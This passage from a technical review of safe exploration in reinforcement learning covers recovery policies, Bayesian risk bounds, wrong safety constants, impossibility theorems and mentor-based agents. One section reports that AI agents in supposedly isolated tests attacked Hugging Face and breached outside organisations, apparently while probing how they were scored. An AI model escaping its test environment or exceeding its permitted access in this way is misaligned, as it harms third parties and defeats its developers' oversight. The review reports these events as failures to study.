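Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by its ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to both counts. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles, its ratio was three times that of the next best method over three runs. The baselines included SQRL, which blocks actions using the same kind of critic but has no separate recovery policy.

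These scores leave out the violations in the recorded data. For the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps involved violations, because the arm was deliberately steered into the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, 363 of 20,000 recorded steps involved violations. Pretraining was essential in that task, though 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. Deliberate collisions at low speed may be worth accepting to avoid uncontrolled ones later, but not if the first contact with a hazard would destroy the machine.

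The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. With the blocks, the recovery policy was already in control in over 95% of cases, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time. Calling a human supervisor instead of the recovery policy, as Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest, would help only when the critic detects the danger.

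### Learning around interventions

Relabelling works for algorithms that learn from stored data, but it biases algorithms that assume the current policy chose every action, such as PPO. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by changing the policy gradient to

E[ Σ over steps t inside the safe region of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

where R is the return of the whole episode. Steps taken by the recovery controller count towards the return, but the update does not treat them as the policy's own choices. The estimate is unbiased for the return of the combined system, because the recovery controller doesn't depend on the parameters that the agent is adjusting.

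In simulation, with ten runs per robot, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls than PPO on a two-legged runner, 43 times fewer on a four-legged robot called Ant, and 21 times fewer on a model of the commercial Unitree Go1. Its final reward was at least as high as PPO's. On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery attempts ended in a fall, but every SafeExplorer run reached the success threshold, while no run of the five baselines did.

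The comparison starts with a working recovery controller and a safe region defined by the designer, so it does not show that an agent can learn from scratch with so few falls. If the controller was trained by reinforcement learning, falls also occurred during that training. Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim that the method is practical on hardware yet, since learning from scratch still takes as many samples as simulations usually provide.

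Current methods also still often violate safety constraints during training. In a simulated humanoid task from the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), all but one of the methods exceeded the cost budget during training, although all met it at the end.

### A belief about every transition

A safety critic usually gives one number, which does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over the dynamics instead. For each state and action, the agent stores a count αⱼ for every possible next state j, starting from prior values, and adds 1 to the count of the state it actually reaches. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, in which the probability of reaching j has

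mean = αⱼ/α₀ and variance = αⱼ(α₀ − αⱼ) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1))

where α₀ is the sum of the counts. The agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, so it has to learn only how likely its actions are to take it there.

It calculates the risk of entering an unsafe state within m steps by working backwards from the unsafe states it can see, assuming that it will choose the safest-looking action at each later step. A linear approximation then turns the uncertainty about individual transitions into a variance V for this risk. By Cantelli's inequality, if the approximations are accurate, the agent can be confident at level C that the risk is at most

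Φ = mean risk + √( V · C/(1 − C) )

It permits only actions with Φ below a chosen limit, and picks among them by expected reward. If no action qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest mean risk. C starts high and falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the agent becomes less demanding.

Suppose a rover is next to one unsafe cell and an action has five possible outcomes, each with a prior count of 1. The mean one-step risk is 0.2, and at C = 0.9 the upper bound is 0.69. After 20 tries without entering the unsafe cell, the mean falls to 1/25 = 0.04 and the bound to about 0.16. The rover may then use the action if the risk limit is 0.33, but a limit of 0.01 requires a total of 395 such tries, or 95 even if C has fallen to zero.

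Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and moved in a random wrong direction 4% of the time. The informative prior matched the true dynamics. The weak prior assumed that 25% of moves would go wrong. With five actions, the averages over ten runs were:

| Prior | Risk limit | Crossings | Failures | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
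| Uninformative | 0.33 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 500 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 1,500 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 500 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Informative | 0.01 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 500 |
| Informative | 0.003 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 500 |
| None (Q-learning with a penalty) | – | 414.6 | 990.5 | 1,500 |

The uninformative prior did much worse with the stricter limit. No action near the water could meet the limit, so the agent chose at random on its first visit to a cell there. If nothing went wrong, that action had the lowest mean risk, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one cell it kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped. The weak prior had fewer failures than the accurate one at the same limit, probably because it overestimated the danger. That did not help with nine actions, where the agent crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5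 times.

In a Pacman game with an uninformative prior, looking three steps ahead instead of two reduced the number of failures from 77 to 68. But each run stopped once 75% of its episodes had succeeded, so about a quarter of the episodes failed in both cases. The longer horizon made learning faster but did not lower the failure rate. Q-learning did not win once in 1,500 episodes.

Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimates converge to the true risks if the agent tries every reachable action in every state infinitely often. Blocking risky actions makes that condition harder to meet.

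### How many clean trials a small risk requires

However an agent learns, there is a limit to what a record without failures can establish. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds for large n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is a five-minute drive, the trials take 2,500 hours, or more than three months of continuous driving. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000 meets the target but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

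The trials must also test the same policy under the same conditions. An agent that updates its policy after every 100 trials has at most 100 trials without a failure for each version, which can bound the failure rate at no lower than 3%. Verifying CSC's threshold of 0.0003 for a single state and action would take about 10,000 trials without a failure. The critic can pool evidence from similar states, but the result depends on how similar those states are.

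The same arithmetic applies with a Bayesian prior. With the uninformative prior in the rover example, the 95% limit on the failure probability after n clean tries is about 3/(n + 4). With the informative prior from the bridge test, it is about 3/(n + 99), as if 95 more clean tries had been run. If nobody has run them, the extra confidence comes from the designer's assumptions.

### Simulation, near misses and recorded data

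In simulation, 30,000 trials may take minutes, and failures damage nothing. If no trial fails, that bounds the probability of failure only in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out a wheel fault that tips the real rover on one drive in 1,000. The real failure rate is then at least ten times the target, and more simulated trials will never reveal it. Simulation is most useful for finding failures and training a critic or recovery policy on them. A low failure rate in simulation is evidence of a low real failure rate only if someone has checked the simulator against the real machine in the situations that cause failures.

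Near misses provide more data than failures because they happen more often. If a rover rolls over once in 10,000 drives and comes close 100 times as often, 30,000 drives produce about three rollovers and 300 near misses. An estimate of the rollover rate has a statistical error of about 58% if it is based on the rollovers and 6% if it is based on the near misses. The second estimate requires the 100-to-1 ratio to be known and to stay the same as the agent learns. Near misses also provide little information about hazards that give no warning, such as a thin crust over a hole.

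In one of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tests, a simulated car failed once it had spent 25 steps in traps during an episode. When the critic received a signal for every step in a trap, instead of only at failure, it could learn about impending failure, and CSC had significantly fewer failures than the baselines. The signal was a useful warning because every step in a trap brought the car closer to failure by a known amount.

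An agent can start learning what is dangerous from recorded data, without any new failures. In the same car task, adding 1,000 recorded steps that people had marked as safe or unsafe reduced CSC's failures substantially. But Daneshmand and colleagues point out that an agent can learn only what the dataset covers. Records from careful operators are especially misleading. If experienced drivers always slow down near a ledge, their logs may contain many safe passages and no falls, and a critic trained on them can rate the ledge as safe even for a rover at full speed.

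## When the prior safety knowledge is wrong or incomplete

The theorems for certified safe sets account for chance errors but assume that the inputs are correct. SafeMDP's failure probability δ covers only the chance that noisy readings mislead the rover. If the seed, the constant L or another input is wrong, the theorem no longer applies, but the rover follows the same steps with the same apparent confidence.

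### A seed that is not safe

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, assumes that the seed states are safe. Before any measurement, it gives each seed state an interval for g from h upwards, and it intersects all later intervals with this one. Suppose h = 0 and the true g of a seed state is −0.05. A reading accurate to within 0.1 that happens to equal the true value gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.05. The intersection keeps only the part from 0 to 0.05, so the state still counts as safe.

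If the true value is −0.3, the two intervals do not overlap, which would reveal the error. However, the published algorithm has no step for an empty interval. The designer would have to add one, and it would help only if the rover survived long enough to take the reading. CoLSafe-MDP, a recent method by Murali and colleagues, initialises its seed in the same way.

The error does not spread far by itself, because a lower bound of exactly h is too low to certify any neighbouring state. But the rover may still plan a return route through the unsafe state.

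### A wrong smoothness constant

On the strip of seven cells, g is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, so only cell 4 is below the safety threshold h = 0. The true constant is L = 0.4, and readings are accurate to within 0.1. If the designer sets L = 0.2 instead, the reading at cell 0 still gives a lower bound of 0.9 there, but the safety test then computes a lower bound of 0.9 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.1 for cell 4. This is above h, so cell 4 passes the test before the rover has moved.

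The rover can add only cells one step away, so it visits cells 1, 2 and 3 first. The reading at cell 3 has a lower bound of 0.1, which is too low to certify cell 4. However, the rule requires support from only one certified cell. The reading at cell 0 provides it, so the rover drives into cell 4.

The rover had no clear warning. The readings at cells 2 and 3 are 0.6 and 0.2, a drop of 0.4 where L allows 0.2. But each reading may be off by 0.1, so the true values could be 0.5 and 0.3, which L just allows. The rover gets the first reading that contradicts L in cell 4. With readings accurate to 0.05, the contradiction would have appeared at cell 3, and a rover that checked for contradictions could have stopped there. SafeMDP does not check for them, and it even keeps cell 4 in the certified set after the rover has measured it, because the reading at cell 0 still supports including it.

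Other values of L give these results:

| Assumed L | Cells in the final certified set |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0 to 4, including the unsafe cell |
| 0.3 | 0 to 3 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0 to 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 and 1 |
| 1.2 | 0 only |

An L of 0.3 is also too low, yet the rover commits no violations, so a run without violations does not show that L was right. With L at 1.2, the rover never leaves its seed. It stops because it has no expanders left. A complete exploration ends the same way, and the rover's records are not enough to tell the two apart.

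### Safe ground beyond a barrier

Cells 5 and 6 are missing from every row of the table. When L is correct, any barrier of unsafe ground has this effect. Suppose an unsafe state u lies at distance d(s, u) from the state s where the rover takes a reading. Since g(u) is below h, g(s) must be below h + L · d(s, u). For any state s′ farther away than u,

g(s) − L · d(s, s′) < h

so s′ fails the test. In two dimensions, each reading certifies a circle, and the circle has to end before the nearest unsafe point. If a ring of unsafe ground surrounds a safe plateau, no circle centred outside the ring can include any part of the plateau.

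A poorly chosen initial safe set can limit the search even without a barrier. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning mobile networks, notes that a SafeOpt-style algorithm with a poor initial set and cautious settings may never leave that set.

### Constants that users cannot know

Methods based on Gaussian processes usually need a second constant, a bound B on the norm that measures the roughness of g. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that users have no way to find it. In the version of the theory they recommend, each confidence interval extends B standard deviations either way, plus an amount that depends on the noise, the data and δ. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had set the width by a rule of thumb, often a fixed number of standard deviations such as 2, 3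 or 4, which loses the guarantee.

Mathematicians can describe the norm exactly in several ways, for instance as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. But Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case in which an engineer could turn knowledge about a machine into an upper limit on the norm. Calculations from sampled values give lower limits, which are no use for safety. The user also cannot try several values of B, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

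An experiment measured the consequences by running each algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. Each run had 20 trials. Performance is how far the best setting found lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
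| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, fixed at 2 standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs had violations, while the average across functions was about 4%. The worst function matters because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and an engineer has only one machine to tune. An average below the 1% that the chosen δ permits, as with B = 2.5, therefore doesn't show that the guarantee holds. With the correct B, no runs had violations, but nearly a third never got started. Doubling the correct B as a precaution kept two thirds of runs from starting.

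A wrong kernel also causes violations. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs when the assumed length-scale was four times too long. For the worst function, they report violations in 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%. The worst function's rate can't be lower than the average, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Their remedy, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), drops B from the safety test. If a trial at setting x gave the reading y, another setting x′ counts as safe when

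y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is a limit on the size of the noise. If L and E are correct, safety is certain, not just probable. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a badly chosen kernel can slow the search but cannot cause a violation. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and they suspect that there are cases where it fails to.

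LoSBO had no safety violations in its tests, but the tests barely addressed the hard part, which is choosing L. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the absence of violations follows from the proof. The calculations on the strip used the same formula, with E = 0.1. With L = 0.2, LoSBO could try cell 4 on its second trial, since it doesn't have to drive through the cells in between.

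LoSBO's advantage is that an engineer can relate its bound L, a maximum rate of change, to the machine, but cannot do this with B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners must judge it case by case. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, says that finding such a bound in practice "is not trivial".

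### Estimating the constants from data

The agent could perhaps learn the constants from its own readings. Murali and colleagues say that L can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the roughness bound. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating the constants this way where no violation is acceptable, because the trials that supply the data must already be safe.

The strip example supports the objection. The readings at cells 0, 1 and 2 are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so a rover that uses the steepest slope it has seen will set L to 0.2, the value that certifies cell 4. It avoids cell 4 only because the ground gets steeper one cell earlier. At cell 3 its estimate rises to 0.4, and cell 4 no longer passes if the rover repeats the test for every cell. If g had dropped from 0.6 at cell 2 to −0.1 at cell 3, the rover would have learned of the steeper slope only after entering the unsafe cell.

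Sudden drops of this kind may be common at the edge of safety. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that multiplies any deviation by a constant at each step. Over 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if the constant is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if it is 1.0001. A tiny change in the constant can therefore make the system unstable, and readings from stable settings give little warning. Tokmak and colleagues use the example to argue for local estimates, so that roughness in a distant unsafe region does not restrict exploration near the agent. But as the agent expands its safe set, it keeps moving towards the unsafe region.

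Their algorithm estimates B after every trial. It generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates the norm of each, and chooses a B near the high end of these norms. The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions. On a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the constraint when B was set to 1 and failed to find the best setting when B was set to 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the best setting. It also tuned a real inverted pendulum over 30 trials, all of them safe. An earlier version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), estimated B with statistical guarantees, but without a proof that the resulting algorithm was safe.

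The proof in the 2025 paper assumes that the norms of the random functions and of the real function come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the real function's distribution, so the random functions amount to prior knowledge about the real one. The 200 test functions were also random combinations of kernel functions, so they are a weak test of this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, the settings used in the experiments guarantee only about an 89% probability of a run without violations. Most of the remaining 11% is the permitted chance that B is too low.

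*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that needs neither constant. Instead, the designer supplies a way to generate random functions that behave like the unknown one. The algorithm adjusts these functions to fit the readings, and at each setting it uses their lowest and highest values as the confidence interval. With 1,000 settings, one reward and one constraint, the basic theorem requires about 41,000 random functions for the intervals to contain the true values with 90% probability at 99% confidence. Generating them requires only computing time. In a test on a real pendulum, the algorithm ran for 20 iterations without a violation.

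This method can represent a sheer ledge, which a modest L rules out, but only if the designer includes ledges in the generator. If the generator produces only gentle slopes, the highest and lowest functions will both slope gently, even where the real ground has a ledge. Tokmak and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) applies a related sampling technique to a wider range of noise, but still needs a safe seed. It notes that most algorithms in this field set the width of the interval by hand, so their guarantees do not apply in practice. The 2024 criticism therefore still applies, even though better alternatives now exist. Each alternative replaces a number the designer cannot know with a description of which functions are plausible. This description is easier to discuss and to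 test against other machines, but it can also be wrong.

### Misleading readings, changing ground and unmeasured harm

The safety tests assume that the rover can measure g and that the errors average out. Suppose L is correct at 0.4, but a badly mounted sensor adds 0.4 to every reading on the strip. The rover then reads 0.6 in cell 3 instead of 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0.5. Cell 4 passes because 0.5 − 0.4 is positive. The rover enters cell 4, reads 0.3, and records the cell as safe, although the true value is −0.1.

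A wrong L eventually produced two readings that could not both be true, but a constant bias leaves the differences between readings unchanged, so the rover cannot detect it. Only an independent instrument or visible damage would reveal it. Random noise can cause the opposite mistake, because a safe setting near the threshold may give a reading below h and set off an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E in their tests to avoid such false alarms.

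The guarantees of SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP also assume that g stays the same, and their certified sets do not shrink when conditions get worse. Suppose g at cell 3 falls from 0.2 to −0.1 after a storm. The cell stays in the certified set, so the rover may drive back into it. A new reading there gives an interval from −0.2 to 0, which doesn't overlap the old interval from 0.1 to 0.3. A rover that compared the two could detect the change, but it would already be in the unsafe cell.

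A smaller decline is harder to detect. If g falls to 0.05, the new interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, and the intersection runs from 0.1 to 0.15. The rover then uses a lower bound of 0.1 for g, twice the true value. ST-SafeMDP allows for such changes, but it assumes a limit on how fast g can change, and that limit could also be wrong.

The last assumption is that g covers the harm that matters. If g measures tilt, a rover can stay within its limit on every step and still sink into soft sand. Fiedler and colleagues mention medical uses in which the function is a patient's comfort under different treatment settings. A setting that caused painless tissue damage would score well. In both cases, the theorem's guarantee about g would hold, but the agent could not detect the harm because its readings don't measure it. Several of these algorithms allow more than one safety function, so a designer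 who anticipates sinking or tissue damage can add a function for it.

### Test environments that were not closed

In 2026, some AI developers discovered that they had relied on a false assumption about where their agents could do harm. They train and test language models as agents that use software tools, in computer environments meant to be isolated from the outside world. Developers can let an agent try almost anything in such an environment, just as a quadcopter can try any manoeuvre if it flies high enough.

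OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026) says that the company's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026).

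Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). OpenAI's post "Path to Astra" (September 2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026).

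In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training contacted an outside system. "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites..." (Associated Press, September 2026) links it to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

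This case resembles a wrong safe seed in that the developers treated a region as safe before learning started, and every later step relied on that judgment. The warning also came from outside, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The comparison is loose in other respects. No one had measured a safety function or proved a theorem about these environments, so no formal guarantee failed. The mistake was also more about where actions could lead than about which states were safe. A rover finds a bad patch in its seed only if its route crosses it, whereas an agent trained to earn reward may search for anything that affects its score. METR judged that the agents in the July attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Such a search may soon find a gap that random actions would almost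 never find.

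## No prior safety knowledge: impossibility results and asking for help

A designer can give an agent wrong knowledge about safety, or none at all. An agent that starts with none cannot tell an excellent action from a fatal one without trying them, and a fatal action leaves the agent no chance to use what it learned.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a rover gets a reward of 1 per step by working on a plain and has never driven over the ridge to the east. Beyond the ridge there could be ground where it would get 2 per step forever, or a pit where it would get nothing forever. Everything the rover can observe from the plain is the same in both cases.

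Let q be the probability that the rover crosses the ridge in the first half of a run of T steps. Until it crosses, it has the same observations in both worlds, so q is the same in both. In the good world, it stays on the plain for the whole first half with probability 1 − q and then loses at least T/2 in reward, so its expected loss is at least (1 − q)T/2. In the bad world, it enters the pit during the first half with probability q and also loses at least T/2, so its expected loss is at least qT/2. These add up to at least T/2, so in one of the worlds the expected loss is at least T/4, or 1/4 per step. Therefore no rule for choosing actions, random or deterministic, makes the average loss per step go to zero in both worlds.

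In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) gives a version in which the agent has tried neither of two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, and the two worlds differ only in which action is which. Some theorists avoid the problem without assuming resets or an absence of traps. They divide time into episodes and count only what the agent loses from the start of the current episode onwards, so later losses from a trap it entered in an earlier episode don't count. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

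The argument does not apply to the methods in earlier sections because their prior knowledge rules out one of the worlds. For example, a known Lipschitz constant L rules out a pit right beside ground with a wide safety margin.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that are certain to act optimally in the end. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The next observation and reward, which lies between 0 and 1, may depend on the whole history, and nobody resets the agent. The value V of a policy after a given history is the discounted reward it expects from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

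V\*(history up to t) − V^π(history up to t) → 0 with probability 1

where V\* is the highest value that any policy could achieve after the same history. For weak asymptotic optimality, only the average of this gap over time has to go to zero.

This standard is lenient in one respect. The agent can make any number of mistakes first, and the comparison always starts from the situation those mistakes have left it in. An agent stuck in a pit where every policy earns no reward therefore counts as optimal.

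By the theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment meets one further condition, then with probability 1 any event E either happens or becomes inaccessible. E remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan of k steps would cause E with probability at least some ε > 0. If E is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that a person or an autopilot would have lost much of its normal capacity.

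The further condition is the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that in the true environment the agent's value does not approach 1. No course of action earns almost the maximum reward at almost every step forever, although the agent may receive the maximum reward now and then. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan from a recurring situation only nine times and never again.
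2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has tried the plan ten times, and pays the maximum reward forever after that. A computer could calculate its probabilities, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too.
3. Because the agent never makes the tenth attempt, it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. In the second one, it keeps passing up a chance to reach a value of 1, while its own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption.
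4. The gap to the optimal value therefore never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. So the agent must try the plan infinitely often.
5. If each attempt causes E with probability at least ε, the chance that E has not happened after j separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ʲ, which goes to zero.

For multi-step plans, the proof uses induction on plan length, because the agent might start a plan many times and always abandon it before the last step. With ε = 0.001, the chance of avoiding E is at most 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000.

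The imagined environment plays the same role as the good world beyond the ridge. The agent cannot rule out that one more attempt leads to paradise, so a guarantee that holds in every environment requires it to make that attempt. Almost the same result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the recurring situation must take up a positive share of all time steps. According to Cohen and colleagues, the theorems apply to all existing asymptotically optimal agents, even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

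### How much the theorem rules out

A practical agent does not have to be asymptotically optimal. The definition covers environments in which the thousandth fall off a ledge brings a huge reward, and an engineer can exclude these. The theorem also does not limit how long a disaster may take to happen or how rare the dangerous attempts may become, so a rover with a ten-year mission could follow an asymptotically optimal policy and still be likely to finish undamaged. Becoming unable to reach a particular disaster can also be harmless, as when a rover moves permanently to a region without ledges.

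Cohen and colleagues recommend giving up the goal. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out whether he was missing a great opportunity.

An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior belief can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 before some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying the second action once at the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If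 the action would have started to give 1 at step 150, the agent unknowingly loses 0.5 per step from then on.

This agent has only exchanged one risk for another. Whether it stops exploring too early or too late depends on its prior, and it cannot tell from its experience whether that prior was sensible.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

If the agent can ask someone which action to take, it can learn about an action without choosing it blindly. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which keeps one probability distribution over possible environments and another over its mentor's possible policies. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to the mentor and observes what happens.

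It decides when to do this by estimating how much it would learn. The expected information gain from following the mentor for m steps is the average amount by which its beliefs would change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The probability of handing over control is

β = Σ over m ≥ 1 of Σ over k from 0 to m − 1 of 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, (η/m) · I(m, k))

where I(m, k) is the gain that the agent expected k steps ago from m steps with the mentor, and η sets how eager it is to ask. The weights add up to 1, so β is always a probability. The terms for earlier steps keep β high for long enough that the mentor has a chance to complete a whole stretch of m steps.

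With probability 1, Mentee's probability of asking the mentor for help goes to zero, and its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. The first guarantee holds because the agent starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. The second holds because the agent eventually predicts the results of both policies correctly and would detect if the mentor's were better. The mentor need not be an expert, and Mentee may outperform it. Both guarantees require the true environment and the mentor's actual policy to be among the possibilities that the agent considers from the start.

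Mentee is safe only in its exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen. This would not violate the reward guarantee, which compares Mentee's reward with what a mentor would earn by taking over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee were at the bottom of a pit, both would earn nothing.

The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which a fifth of the cells, on average, held traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage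 points). The other agents had no mentor, so the comparison with them mostly measures the value of access to someone who knows where the traps are. The comparison with the mentor, whose only skill was avoiding traps, is more informative.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy had proved a stronger kind of guarantee a year earlier, for a smaller class of problems. The loss is measured against the best policy from the very beginning, so an agent in a pit keeps paying for its mistake. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent has a list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the dynamics and how the mentor (Kosoy's term is "advisor") behaves. One of them must be correct, and the mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

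- it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and
- it takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some ε.

At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very small. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor would sometimes take that action in that state. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor avoids traps. Otherwise the agent lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs.

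In Kosoy's two worlds, action a is safe in one and action b in the other. The agent cannot certify either action as safe, and it cannot find out which world it is in by experimenting safely, so it asks the mentor. The mentor would never take b in the first world or a in the second. If the mentor takes a, the agent can therefore rule out the second world and act alone from then on.

In the general bounds, 1/(1 − γ) serves as the time horizon, where γ is the discount rate. The total loss grows as the horizon to the power ¾, and the number of questions grows as the horizon to the power ¼. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the total loss becomes 1,000 times larger, so the loss per step falls to a tenth, and the agent asks only ten times as many questions. Unlike Mentee, the agent approaches optimal performance even if the mentor is usually mediocre.

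The bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, four actions, a mentor who acts optimally at least 10% of the time and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 60 trillion steps. Actual performance may be much better, but 100 complete hypotheses is a short list for a rover on unfamiliar terrain.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

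Most learning theory aims to make the average error go to zero. If an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 steps, its error rate is only 1%. But if each error carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the probability of surviving all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A longer run makes this worse even if the error rate falls. An agent that makes 1,000 errors in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1%, but its survival probability is about 5 × 10⁻²³. For an agent to survive 100 errors with probability 99%, each error could carry at most about a 0.01% chance of catastrophe.

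Plaut and colleagues, whose 2024 paper came up earlier for its criticism of CMDP guarantees, therefore maximise a product. At each step t, the agent sees an input xₜ and chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of survival is

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

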